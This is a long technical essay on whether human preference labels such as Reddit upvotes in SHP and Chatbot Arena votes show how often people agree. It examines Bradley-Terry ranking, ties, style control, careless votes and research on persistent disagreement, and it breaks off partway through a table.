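Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, both included in SHP. For 65 questions, the experts chose between a highly upvoted answer and one with fewer upvotes. Averaged across fields, they preferred the highly upvoted answer 62.4% of the time. The figure ranged from 40% in technology to 80% in history, although most fields had only ten pairs and history had five. With 65 pairs in total,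 the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true figure could be close to 50%.

The experts agreed with one another more than they agreed with Reddit. Xu and colleagues estimate that two experts preferred the same answer about 80% of the time, but in the four fields with more than one expert, experts preferred the highly upvoted answer only 67% of the time on average. The 80% estimate includes comparisons between human and machine-written answers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because experts agreed more often when both answers came from Reddit.

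This is a reason not to treat upvotes as a substitute for expert judgment, but its implications for SHP are less clear. Experts and ordinary Reddit users may want different things from an answer, and SHP is presented as representing only the users. Xu and colleagues also don't mention any condition on posting times, so some answers may have been less popular only because they were posted late. SHP's timing rule might remove some of those cases.

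In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) studied r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories in response to a prompt. They had eight paid workers rate each of 200 stories with at least 50 upvotes and 200 with zero or fewer. The popular stories received higher ratings, which they took as proof that upvotes reflect human preference. However, they had kept only the 100 stories in each group whose ratings varied least. This selects for agreement, so the remaining ratings can't show how widely people agree in general. The gap in popularity was also extreme, and the unpopular stories would have fallen below SHP's minimum score.

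*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) follows SHP much more closely. It uses SHP's timing rule, requires at least 10 upvotes for each story, and drops pairs where the difference in upvotes is less than 25% of the winner's total. This sets a minimum ratio of about 1.33 between the two scores, well below the cutoff of 2 in the SHP experiment. *LitBench* also balances the data so that longer stories don't win more often.

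Their human study, however, tested a reward model trained on these labels, not the labels themselves. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, used the reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt, and showed these to 46 crowdworkers. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. This only modestly supports the idea that upvotes contain information about taste, especially as the stories were the two extremes of a large set. But the reward model could have failed to learn what Reddit voters liked, or voters' tastes might not carry over to machine-written stories, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the original pairs.

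Each of those pairs had 10 to 13 judges, so Fein and colleagues collected the repeat labels needed to measure agreement. The overall percentages alone don't determine the agreement rate. It would be 51% if people split about 58–42 on every pair, ignoring the 2% not accounted for, but 100% if they were unanimous on every pair and sided with the reward model on 58% of them.

Researchers still use these labels as human judgments. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests reward models on all 2,480 comparisons in the LitBench test set, showing each in both orders for a total of 4,960 predictions. It also keeps duplicate comparisons in the file. Neither practice adds a second, independent label for any comparison, because every copy gets its label from the same upvotes.

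A similar study of SHP wouldn't need to be large. Researchers could draw a few hundred pairs from different posts, spread across low and high score ratios, and have several people judge each one. The results would show whether the judges agree with one another more often as the score ratio rises, and whether the labels also become more reliable, as measured by how often the judges choose SHP's preferred comment.

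## What a Chatbot Arena vote records and what the ranking hides

A Chatbot Arena vote is more direct evidence of preference than a pair of Reddit scores, because one person sees both answers and chooses between them. With Reddit scores, researchers have to infer the choice from posting times and guess who saw which comments. Arena combines millions of votes into one score per model, and that score can be very precise without showing whether the voters agreed with one another.

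### One battle

In the interface that Chiang and colleagues describe, the visitor to each comparison, or "battle", reads two anonymous answers side by side and can choose either model, "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting with the same two models before voting. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most ended after one. In a longer conversation, the single vote covers several answers from each model, and we can't tell which of those answers the visitor based it on.

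Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, later votes on the same answers don't count toward the rankings, and the site picks two new models after every vote, even within the same chat. A visitor therefore can't cast a second blind vote on the same pair of answers, which would test whether they choose consistently. Nobody else votes on that pair either, except in a sample that Chiang and colleagues had experts relabel.

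Arena's video rankings were an exception for a while. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings launched in August 2025 using votes from its Discord server, where several people could vote on the same two videos and the models' names appeared after two votes. A direct estimate of the agreement rate requires two blind votes per pair, which this setup allowed. By March 2026, Arena had limited voting to the person who wrote the prompt.

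Chatbot Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and has since shortened its name to Arena. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The site updates both figures continually. Those 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so the average is only about 100 votes per pair. Many of the models were never on the site at the same time, so some pairs have no votes.

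Some votes now come from people who didn't set out to compare models. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles partway through, and since May it has counted those votes in the rankings. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and favored models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. It corrects the scores for both biases, but only on average, so the correction doesn't show which individual votes would have gone the other way without them.

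### Ties

Arena ranks models by wins and losses, so a tie needs a numerical value. Older ranking code, quoted in a forum post titled *Human level representation?*, gives each model half a win for either "tie" or "both are bad". Two excellent answers and two useless ones therefore have the same effect on the scores.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model also hides agreement. If every visitor finds two models equally good and votes for a tie, each model has a win rate of 50%. If half the visitors strongly prefer one model and half strongly prefer the other, the win rate is still 50%, although everyone agreed in the first example and any two voters in the second are as likely to disagree as to agree. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question what a draw should mean in this kind of ranking. For measuring agreement, it's safest to keep ties as a separate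 answer. The agreement rate requires two labels that name a winner, so dropping ties limits the result to battles in which someone saw a difference.

### From votes to scores

Arena starts with the win matrix, a table with a row and a column for every model. Each cell contains one model's win rate against another, meaning the share of their battles it wins across all prompts and voters. A single cell can combine a request for Python code in English with a request for a poem in Chinese. It also averages over the different answers a model might give to the same prompt.

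In the average, someone who votes 50 times has 50 times the influence of someone who votes once. Arena invites visitors in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like. In January 2024, the site had about 2.7 votes per user.

The next step replaces the table with one score per model, using the Bradley-Terry formula. For any set of scores, the formula gives each battle's actual result some probability. The fitting procedure takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the formula gave the winner a 90% chance, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gave the winner only a 10% chance, the penalty is about 2.3. Arena looks for the scores that make the total penalty as small as possible:

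total penalty = sum over battles of (1 / P) × (−log of the probability given to the actual result)

P is the probability that Arena chooses that pair of models for a battle. Arena shows new and leading models more often, so their battles would dominate the fit without the 1/P weight. If the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each battle between the first pair gets a tenth of the weight, so both pairs count equally. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out its ranking policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears.

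That claim is reasonable for the choice of models but not for the choice of people or prompts, because the weights don't correct for who visits the site or what they ask. If programmers cast half the votes, their tastes make up about half of the average.

The Bradley-Terry fit also gives each model a single score across all opponents. If a model does better against one rival and worse against another than the formula predicts, its score is a compromise between the two results.

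Finally, Arena rescales the scores to look like chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes this as purely cosmetic. If a gap means the same as it does in chess, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 points. The top two models in November 2026 scored 1,527 and 1,520, and that 7-point gap gives the leader only a 51% chance of winning a battle between them. The 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place gives the leader a 55% chance.

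### What the confidence intervals measure

A confidence interval shows how far a score might move if Arena collected a new set of votes in the same way. Arena used to calculate its intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the existing votes, refitting the scores each time and measuring how much they varied. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues note that such a formula can be valid even when win rates don't follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

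LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the rankings, includes an example using a public set of votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with a score of 1,124 (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131), and OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079 (1,073 to 1,086).

Arena turns these intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above o3's, so o3 could be as high as second. A model's worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Eight of the other models in the top ten have intervals that reach above the bottom of o3's, so its worst possible rank is ninth or lower.

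These ranges are useful for not reading too much into small differences in rank. But they describe uncertainty about the average, so they can be narrow even when voters are divided. They may also be somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats each battle as independent evidence. Fifty votes from one person who strongly likes bullet points contain less information about visitors in general than fifty votes from different people.

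### Adjusting for style

Voters may choose an answer because it is long or neatly formatted rather than because its content is better. Arena tries to separate these reasons with style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + g × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) + similar terms for headers, bold text and lists

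The number g measures how much voters favor length, and the fit estimates it from the same votes as the scores. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative to how long the answers are. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the style features.

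Li and colleagues caution that they didn't randomly vary the length of answers, so they can't be sure that answers won votes because of their length. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, so the adjustment could remove some of the effect of quality along with the effect of style.

For measuring agreement, the more important limitation is that every voter gets the same length coefficient, g. Suppose half of voters always choose the longer answer and half always choose the shorter one. Their preferences cancel out and the estimate of g is zero, as if nobody cared about length, even though length decided every vote. When g is large, we can tell that voters lean toward longer answers on average, but not how many of them do.

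The adjusted scores also reflect the votes less directly. They estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, a comparison that few visitors saw.

### Two ways to win 70% of battles

Suppose model A wins 70% of its battles against model B. There are two very different ways this could happen.

In the first case, everyone has the same preferences, and the models are good at different things. On 70% of prompts, every visitor would prefer A's answer, and on the other 30%, every visitor would prefer B's. Two people who judged the same pair of answers would always agree.

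In the second, on every prompt, 70% of visitors would prefer A's answer and 30% would prefer B's, so two people who judged the same pair of answers would agree 58% of the time.

Arena takes one vote on each prompt. If everyone has the same preferences, A gets the vote when the prompt is one on which A is better, which has a 70% chance of happening in each battle. If visitors are divided, A gets the vote when the visitor prefers A, which also has a 70% chance. If battles are independent, the number of votes for A follows the same distribution in both cases.

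| | Everyone agrees on each prompt | Visitors split 70–30 on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which most people prefer A | 70% | 100% |
| Expected votes for A in 1,000 battles | 700 | 700 |
| 95% margin of error on A's win rate | ±2.8 points | ±2.8 points |
| A's lead on the chess-style scale | 147 points | 147 points |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 58% |

With 100,000 battles, the margin of error falls to about 0.3 points in both columns, but the agreement rates stay at 100% and 58%. A narrow confidence interval therefore shows that Arena has estimated an average well, not that voters agree. Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the rankings more reliable and representative. They do make the rankings more reliable in this sense, but more votes from the same kinds of people don't make them more representative.

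The difference matters when choosing a chatbot. If all users agree on each prompt, the best chatbot depends on the task, and a company could satisfy everyone by sending B the 30% of prompts where users prefer it. If users are split 70% to 30% on every prompt, knowing the task doesn't help. The company would have to know which users prefer B, and giving everyone A would disappoint 30% of them each time.

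A 51% win rate between two models at the top of the leaderboard could mean that visitors are almost evenly divided on every prompt, or that they agree completely and each model is better on about half of the prompts. The truth is probably somewhere in between. People may largely agree about whether a piece of code works and disagree about which of two jokes is funnier.

Only repeat labels could distinguish these cases directly, and even the prompts seldom recur on Arena. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that, in a collection of 128,287 votes, different pairs of models almost never answered the same prompt.

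### Careless votes and matters of taste

Arena's visitors come for free access to chatbots, and some may vote without reading much. The examples so far have assumed that every voter reads both answers and chooses sincerely. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much careless votes could affect the rankings.

Researchers took a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced some of the votes with random ones, recalculated the ranking and checked the positions of three models. With 10% of votes replaced, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st. Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

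On average, random votes pull every win rate toward 50%. If one vote in ten is a coin flip, a 70% win rate becomes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. This narrows the gaps between models without favoring any model, so the changes in rank probably came from chance differences between models that were already close. The 64 models took part in only about 1,700 battles each on average, and the three test models together appeared in less than 10% of the data. The current leaderboard has far more votes, so the same share of careless voting might change its ranks less, though its leading models are also very close.

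Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. Zhao and colleagues chose 10% as an illustration and say they cannot estimate the true figure. Deliberate manipulation can also distort the rankings.

Careless votes also lower the agreement rate, and they lower it more when people agree more to begin with. In the example where everyone agrees on each prompt, making 10% of votes random would reduce the agreement rate from 100% to about 90%. Where visitors split 70–30, it would fall from 58% to 56%. A's win rate would be 68% in both cases.

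Zhao and colleagues argue that careless votes are often hard to tell from sincere ones, and so harder to remove, because sincere people disagree so much about open-ended questions. To show this, they recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged answers from four models to questions such as how to improve the education system. They rated each answer separately on its thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

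Zhao and colleagues measured agreement for four pairs of models on each of the five qualities, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers. They appear to have multiplied the 20 results by 100. On kappa's usual scale, the results run from about −0.12 to 0.27, with a median of about 0.06, and five are below zero. For a choice between two options with evenly split labels, a kappa of 0.06 would mean that two people agree 53% of the time.

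This is striking for such careful annotators, but it doesn't estimate agreement on Arena. Only four students took part, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose subjective questions, whereas many Arena visitors ask about code or mathematics. The students also rated separate qualities instead of choosing a winner. Zhao and colleagues expect overall choices to be even less consistent, because each person can decide what matters. They may be right, but people could also disagree about how well an answer is organized and still agree that it's the better one.

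The study shows why low agreement doesn't prove that voters were careless. If 70% of the votes on a prompt go to answer A, all the voters may be sincere, with 30% consistently preferring B's style. The same split would also result if 40% of the voters read the answers and all preferred A, while the other 60% chose at random, because half of the random votes would go to A (40% + 30% = 70%).

A single vote for B looks the same in both cases. A second vote from someone else wouldn't distinguish the cases, because the agreement rate is 58% in both. You would have to ask the same people again to learn whose preferences were settled.

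Arena has neither kind of repeat label, so it has to look for careless voters rather than individual careless votes. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more in their overall judgments. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual patterns. Any such method needs many votes from each person, but users in the early data averaged only 2.7 votes, so most had cast too few to judge.

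## What single labels leave undetermined

Single labels don't determine how often two people would agree about a pair. The two explanations for a 70% win rate on Arena are an example of this problem. Even if we knew how often people agree, we couldn't tell from single labels why they disagree. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve either problem.

### Why the agreement rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%

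Write +1 for a label that picks the first response in a pair and −1 for a label that picks the second. The mean preference on the pair, μ (mu), is the average of these values over everyone who might label it. If a fraction p of people would pick the first response, then:

μ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A unanimous choice gives a μ of 1 or −1, an even split gives 0, and a 70–30 split gives 0.4. In these terms, the agreement rate on one pair is:

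p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + μ²) / 2

A dataset's agreement rate is the average of (1 + μ²) / 2 over its pairs, so we need the average of μ².

One label per pair gives the average of μ but not the average of μ². Each label has an expected value of μ, so the mean of many labels on different pairs is a good estimate of the average μ. But squaring a label doesn't help, because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. To estimate μ², we need to multiply labels from two different people on the same pair. Saravanan and colleagues give the general formula for n independent labels on a pair:

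estimate of μ² = (n × (mean label)² − 1) / (n − 1)

With two labels, this equals 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and its average over many pairs converges to the average μ². With one label, it is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

In a dataset with randomized answer order, even the average of μ is uninformative. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of μ, so the average is zero whatever people prefer. Three very different datasets would therefore give the same single labels:

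| | Labels for the first response | Average μ² | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People split evenly on every pair | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| People split evenly on half the pairs and are unanimous on the rest | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| People are unanimous on every pair | 50% | 1 | 100% |

A million more labels, each on a new pair, would fit all three rows equally well. Neither extreme is believable, since almost everyone would prefer a sensible answer to gibberish and people surely differ about some jokes. But we know this from outside the data, and the labels don't show where between the extremes the actual level of agreement falls.

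We can raise the lower limit by ordering the responses in a way that predicts the winner. If we always list the same model first and it wins 70% of its battles, the average μ is 0.4. The average of μ² is never less than the square of the average μ, so the agreement rate is at least (1 + 0.16) / 2, or 58%. A model trained to predict individual labels can raise the limit further. The upper limit stays at 100%, because a mixture of unanimous pairs can produce any win rate.

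### What a split vote can consist of

With unlimited labels on one pair, we would know μ exactly, and so the agreement rate, but not what kind of disagreement produced it. Saravanan and colleagues set out exactly which possibilities remain.

In their model, each person has stable leanings but may respond differently on different occasions. A response can favor the first answer, favor the second, or express no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and answers that the person can't compare. If the interface forces a choice, someone with no strict preference picks by a fair coin flip. Three numbers describe a pair:

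- μ is the mean preference, as above.
- τ (tau) measures persistent disagreement. Each person has their own mean preference, the average of the answers they would give if asked many times, and τ is the variance of these means across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same leanings and 1 if half of people always pick the first answer and half always pick the second.
- α (alpha) is the share of responses with no strict preference.

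Their theorem covers anonymous forced choices, where nobody knows which votes came from the same person. Even an unlimited number of these votes determines only μ. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The proof first shows that no population can fall outside these limits. If someone has no strict preference a fraction a of the time, the absolute value of their mean preference is at most 1 − a. Averaging this bound over people gives the limit on α. Each person's mean lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most its absolute value, and averaging the squares gives the limit on τ.

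The proof then constructs a population for every point within the limits. If everyone is identical, τ is 0. τ is largest when each person always responds the same way, so that some always pick the first answer, some always pick the second, and a fraction α never have a preference. Both populations can have the same μ and α, so mixing them in different proportions gives every value of τ in between without changing the votes.

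For a 70–30 split, α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If α is 0, τ can be as high as 0.84, which happens when 70% of people are firmly on one side and 30% are firmly on the other. If α is 0.6, τ can be no higher than 0.24, which happens when 40% of people always pick the first answer and the other 60% never have a preference and flip coins, like the careless voters in the earlier Arena example. With α still at 0.6, τ is 0 if every person has no preference 60% of the time and prefers the first answer the rest of the time.

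The fair coin is an optimistic assumption. If people with no preference lean toward one answer when forced to choose, the votes don't even determine μ. For example, if everyone is indifferent but 60% pick the answer on the left, the votes look like a mild 60–40 preference that nobody has. Randomizing positions cancels this bias on average, but it wouldn't cancel a habit of picking the longer answer when in doubt.

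### One even split, three populations

An even split shows the problem most clearly because it fits three populations that have almost nothing in common:

| | Identical people answering at random | Two opposed camps | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement (τ) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No strict preference (α) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forced choices for the first answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
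| Two people agree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Responses that use a tie option | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The people answering at random favor one answer each time they look, but their favorite changes from one occasion to the next. People in the two camps never change their minds. The indifferent people have no favorite and choose only because they have to.

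A chatbot developer should respond to each of these populations differently. If people answer at random, the developer should denoise by treating the variation as error and averaging it away. If there are two camps, averaging produces a chatbot that suits only one or neither, so the developer should personalize by learning which camp each user belongs to. If everyone is indifferent, there is no preference to average or personalize, so the developer should ask again with a better question or more answer options, or leave the pair out.

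Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule with a threshold for each quantity. They ask again if α is above its threshold. Otherwise, they personalize if τ is above its threshold and denoise if it isn't. They check α first because they consider it more cautious to collect better feedback before committing to either personalizing or denoising.

Nobody can apply this rule reliably to anonymous forced choices. If two populations produce the same distribution of votes but call for different actions, a procedure that sees only the votes has the same chance of choosing each action in both, so its chances of error in the two add up to at least 100%. For example, always personalizing is right every time for the two camps and wrong every time for the people answering at random. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because their distribution is the same in both populations.

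Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences between people can come from different values or from different readings of the task. Even a high τ therefore doesn't prove that personalization is the right response. If half the labelers think "better" means more accurate and half think it means more polite, clearer instructions might be the better remedy.

### Which extra labels answer which question

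Repeat labels from the same person identify persistent disagreement. If the two answers are independent apart from the person's stable leanings, then:

disagreement between two people = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement between one person's two answers = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, equals τ / 2. On a pair with a 70–30 split, two people disagree 42% of the time. If one person's two answers differ 30% of the time, the gap is 12 percentage points, so τ is 0.24.

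A 70–30 split fits a population in which 40% of people always pick the first answer and 60% are indifferent. It also fits one in which those 60% have a real preference each time they look, but that preference keeps changing. A tie option would distinguish the two, because 60% of responses would be ties in the first population and none in the second. But a tie option isn't enough by itself to determine τ. If nobody used it on a pair with a 70–30 split, τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.84.

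Repeat labels from the same person also lower the upper limit on agreement, since two people can't agree more often than one person agrees with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choice 68% of the time after three days. If Arena's visitors were equally consistent, the possible range for their agreement rate would shrink from 50–100% to 50–68%. The study was small, so this is only a rough illustration.

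A single "no preference" button combines ties, refusals and answers that people can't compare, so separating them takes separate buttons. Offering the button may also change how people respond, because someone with a slight preference might press it to save effort. The theory doesn't account for this, since it treats lack of preference as a fixed fact that the button only reveals.

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels are enough to choose the right action for each pair. If τ and α are each at least 0.1 from their thresholds and we accept a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 61,000 forced choices, 15,000 repeated judgments and 960 responses with a tie option for a single pair. These are conservative upper limits and far fewer labels would often be enough, but diagnosing individual pairs clearly requires a lot of labeling.

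Estimating the average τ over a dataset is much cheaper. For each of several hundred pairs, researchers could collect two labels from one person, some days apart, and one label from someone else. Comparing the first person's two labels would measure how often people disagree with themselves, and comparing one of those labels with the other person's would measure how often people disagree with each other. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be at most about seven percentage points. The developer would learn how much of the disagreement is persistent on average, but not which pairs have persistent disagreement.

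Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule only on synthetic data generated from the populations in their proofs. They gave every simulated pair 512 forced choices and between 2 and 64 of each kind of extra label. Forced choices alone did about as well as guessing. Adding repeat labels identified the pairs that called for personalization but confused the other two kinds, while adding a tie option identified the pairs that called for asking again. Only adding both reliably identified all three kinds. The test confirms that the formulas work with limited samples, but it does not measure how much real disagreement is persistent.

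### What this means for Arena and SHP

The theorem assumes that we know the distribution of labels on a pair. SHP and Arena give us less than that, at most one draw per pair, so for any particular pair we know neither μ nor the reasons for a split. Extra labels would have to supply both.

Arena lets voters choose a tie but has no planned repeats. If we take its buttons literally, the share of tied votes estimates the average α over all battles. "Both are bad" is harder to interpret, because someone can dislike both answers and still find one worse.

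The share of ties also doesn't show where the ties occur. Suppose 30% of votes are ties and the rest divide evenly between left and right. Every visitor might call a tie on the same 30% of prompts, or 30% of visitors might call a tie on every prompt. If we count a tie as a third possible answer, two visitors judging the same battle could match from 33.5% of the time (0.3² + 0.35² + 0.35²) to 100%.

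SHP has no ties and no repeated labels for the same pair of comments. A reader who likes two comments equally can upvote both or neither, but the dataset doesn't record this.

SHP also differs from the theory in a more basic way. Even if Reddit's scores came from a fair vote between the two comments, the label would show the crowd's choice, not one person's. Crowds can agree much more often than individuals do. If 55% of readers prefer one comment, two random readers agree 50.5% of the time, but the majorities of two separate groups of 101 readers would agree about 74% of the time. Rerunning a Reddit thread with new readers, if that were possible, would therefore measure how repeatable the crowd's choice is, not how often individual readers agree.

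### Two electorates with identical results

Even repeat labels on the same pair wouldn't show whether the voters who dissent on one comparison also dissent on the next. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f, and voters who each have a fixed ranking.

One electorate is polarized, with 60% of voters ranking the models a-b-c-d-e-f and 40% ranking them in reverse order. The other is mixed, with ten groups of equal size that each have a different ranking but all put f fourth.

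In both electorates, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every head-to-head comparison by 60% to 40%. A Bradley-Terry model uses only these results, so it ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

If people try only the top three models in that ranking, a, b and c, everyone in the mixed electorate will find their favorite, but 40% of voters in the polarized electorate will get their three least favorite. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a condition called local stability, which requires that no model outside the top k be preferred to all k by more than 1/k of voters. The ranking fails this condition in the polarized electorate, where 40% of voters prefer f to each of the top three, more than the one-third allowed.

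The measures discussed so far have the same values for both electorates. In each, two voters agree on any comparison 52% of the time, and every voter would give the same answer if asked again, so τ is 0.96. To see the difference, we need to ask the same voter about different pairs. In the polarized electorate, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers e to f, and everyone who prefers b to a also prefers f to e. In the mixed electorate, 60% of voters break that pattern.

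Arena has some votes of this kind, because it shows new models after each vote and many visitors vote more than once. But visitors usually change the prompt between votes too. If someone favors model a on a coding question and model f on a poem, the reason could be the task rather than the camp the voter belongs to. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes each voter ranks the models the same way for every prompt.

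They also tested Arena's ranking method in a partly synthetic simulation. From a public set of Arena votes, they took 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and ranked the models separately for each category. They then simulated voters whose rankings varied randomly around one of these 20 rankings. When the variation was small, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both violated local stability. With moderate variation only the top five did, and with large variation neither did. The simulation creates groups of voters by assuming that each voter follows one category's ranking, so it shows that a ranking like Arena's could shut out a sizable group, but not that real visitors form such groups.

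### When people's types are hidden

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study whether we can recover the camps from their votes if we assume more about how people choose. In their model, each response has measurable features, such as relevance or style. Each person weighs these features in their own way, and the weighted total is their score for the response. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores instead of shared ones.

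One forced choice per person is not enough to determine what people prefer, even with infinitely many voters. Suppose half the population puts one set of weights on the features of a response and the other half puts exactly the opposite weights on them. If one half picks a given response 88% of the time, the other half picks it 12% of the time, and the overall rate is 50%. The same cancellation happens on every pair, however strong the opposing tastes are, so the votes look exactly as they would if nobody cared about any of the features.

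If we don't know which type of user cast each vote, we also can't tell how strongly each type feels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single model for a varied population should aim for the highest average score across types of user, but that anonymous preferences can't reveal this average. For example, a tied vote could come from a population where half of people favor A by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale and half favor B by 1 point, so the average gap is zero. It could also come from one where two-thirds favor A by 1 point and one-third favor B by about 3.2 points, so the average favors B by 0.4 points.

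Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to choose among three responses instead of two. Suppose the only feature that matters is length, and people see a short, a medium and a long answer. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half the population strongly prefers long answers and half strongly prefers short ones, few people choose the medium answer:

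| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The second row assumes that neighboring answers are 2 points apart on each person's scale. Both populations would split 50–50 on every pair of these answers.

A theorem from econometrics generalizes this example. If infinitely many people each make one choice among three or more options, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights, as long as the features vary enough, people's weights are unrelated to the options they see, and extreme weights are rare enough.

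Chidambaram and colleagues can detect persistent disagreement without the repeat labels that Saravanan and colleagues need, because they assume a specific formula for each person's randomness. Under that formula, no individual could choose the short and long answers 44% of the time each and the medium one only 12% of the time, so the pattern has to come from a mixture of people. Without the formula, it could also come from identical people who each sometimes want detail and sometimes want brevity. Three-way choices are therefore a useful addition, but using them to distinguish groups with stable preferences from individuals whose preferences change depends on an assumption that only repeat labels can check.

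The researchers' evidence for three-way choices comes from simulated people with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice among phrases describing personality traits. The researchers then trained models to identify the personality types from these choices. With two phrases to choose from, the best model for each of the opposed types predicted its preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three phrases, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third type. Three-way choices closed only part of the gap to models trained with the true types and plenty of data, which reached 71% to 77%.

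Many different two-way choices from the same person can also reveal that person's weights. This requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, and a realistic description of chatbot answers might need hundreds of features. Each comparison would also need enough repetitions to estimate how often the person makes each choice. Most of Arena's early users cast far too few votes for this.

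## Treating similar votes as if they were repeats

Arena almost never gets a second vote on the same two answers, but many of its votes have something else in common, such as the two models, the voter, the language or the prompt. Researchers can group votes that share one of these and treat two votes from the same group as if they were two labels on one preference pair.

The share of votes that match within a group is only a lower limit on the agreement rate, because people who agree on every prompt can all favor one model on one prompt and a different model on another. Narrower groups can raise that limit. For example, if model A wins 90% of its battles against model B about code and 50% of an equal number about poems, grouping the votes by task raises the limit from 58% to 66%.

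Treating similar votes as repeats requires that people who write a certain kind of prompt vote much as other visitors would on the same answers, and that the two votes come from different people. One person's votes may match because their tastes are consistent, which can raise the share of matches above the rate at which different people agree.

### Votes on the same two models

Grouping votes by model pair produces the win rates in Arena's win matrix. Researchers have used these win rates to test whether one score per model can explain all the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain of models. If A beats C 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.85) and B beats C 60% of the time (0.41), then A should beat B 61% of the time (0.44). We can compare this prediction with A's actual win rate against B.

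In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they averaged the log-odds implied through those opponents. The direct and implied figures came from separate votes. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied ones, almost exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. For related models, the direct results were more lopsided than the implied ones. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that named a winner, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

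They then estimated the size of the effect by adding a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models, in both the older votes and a smaller set of about 136,000 votes from 2025.

| Relationship | Example | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
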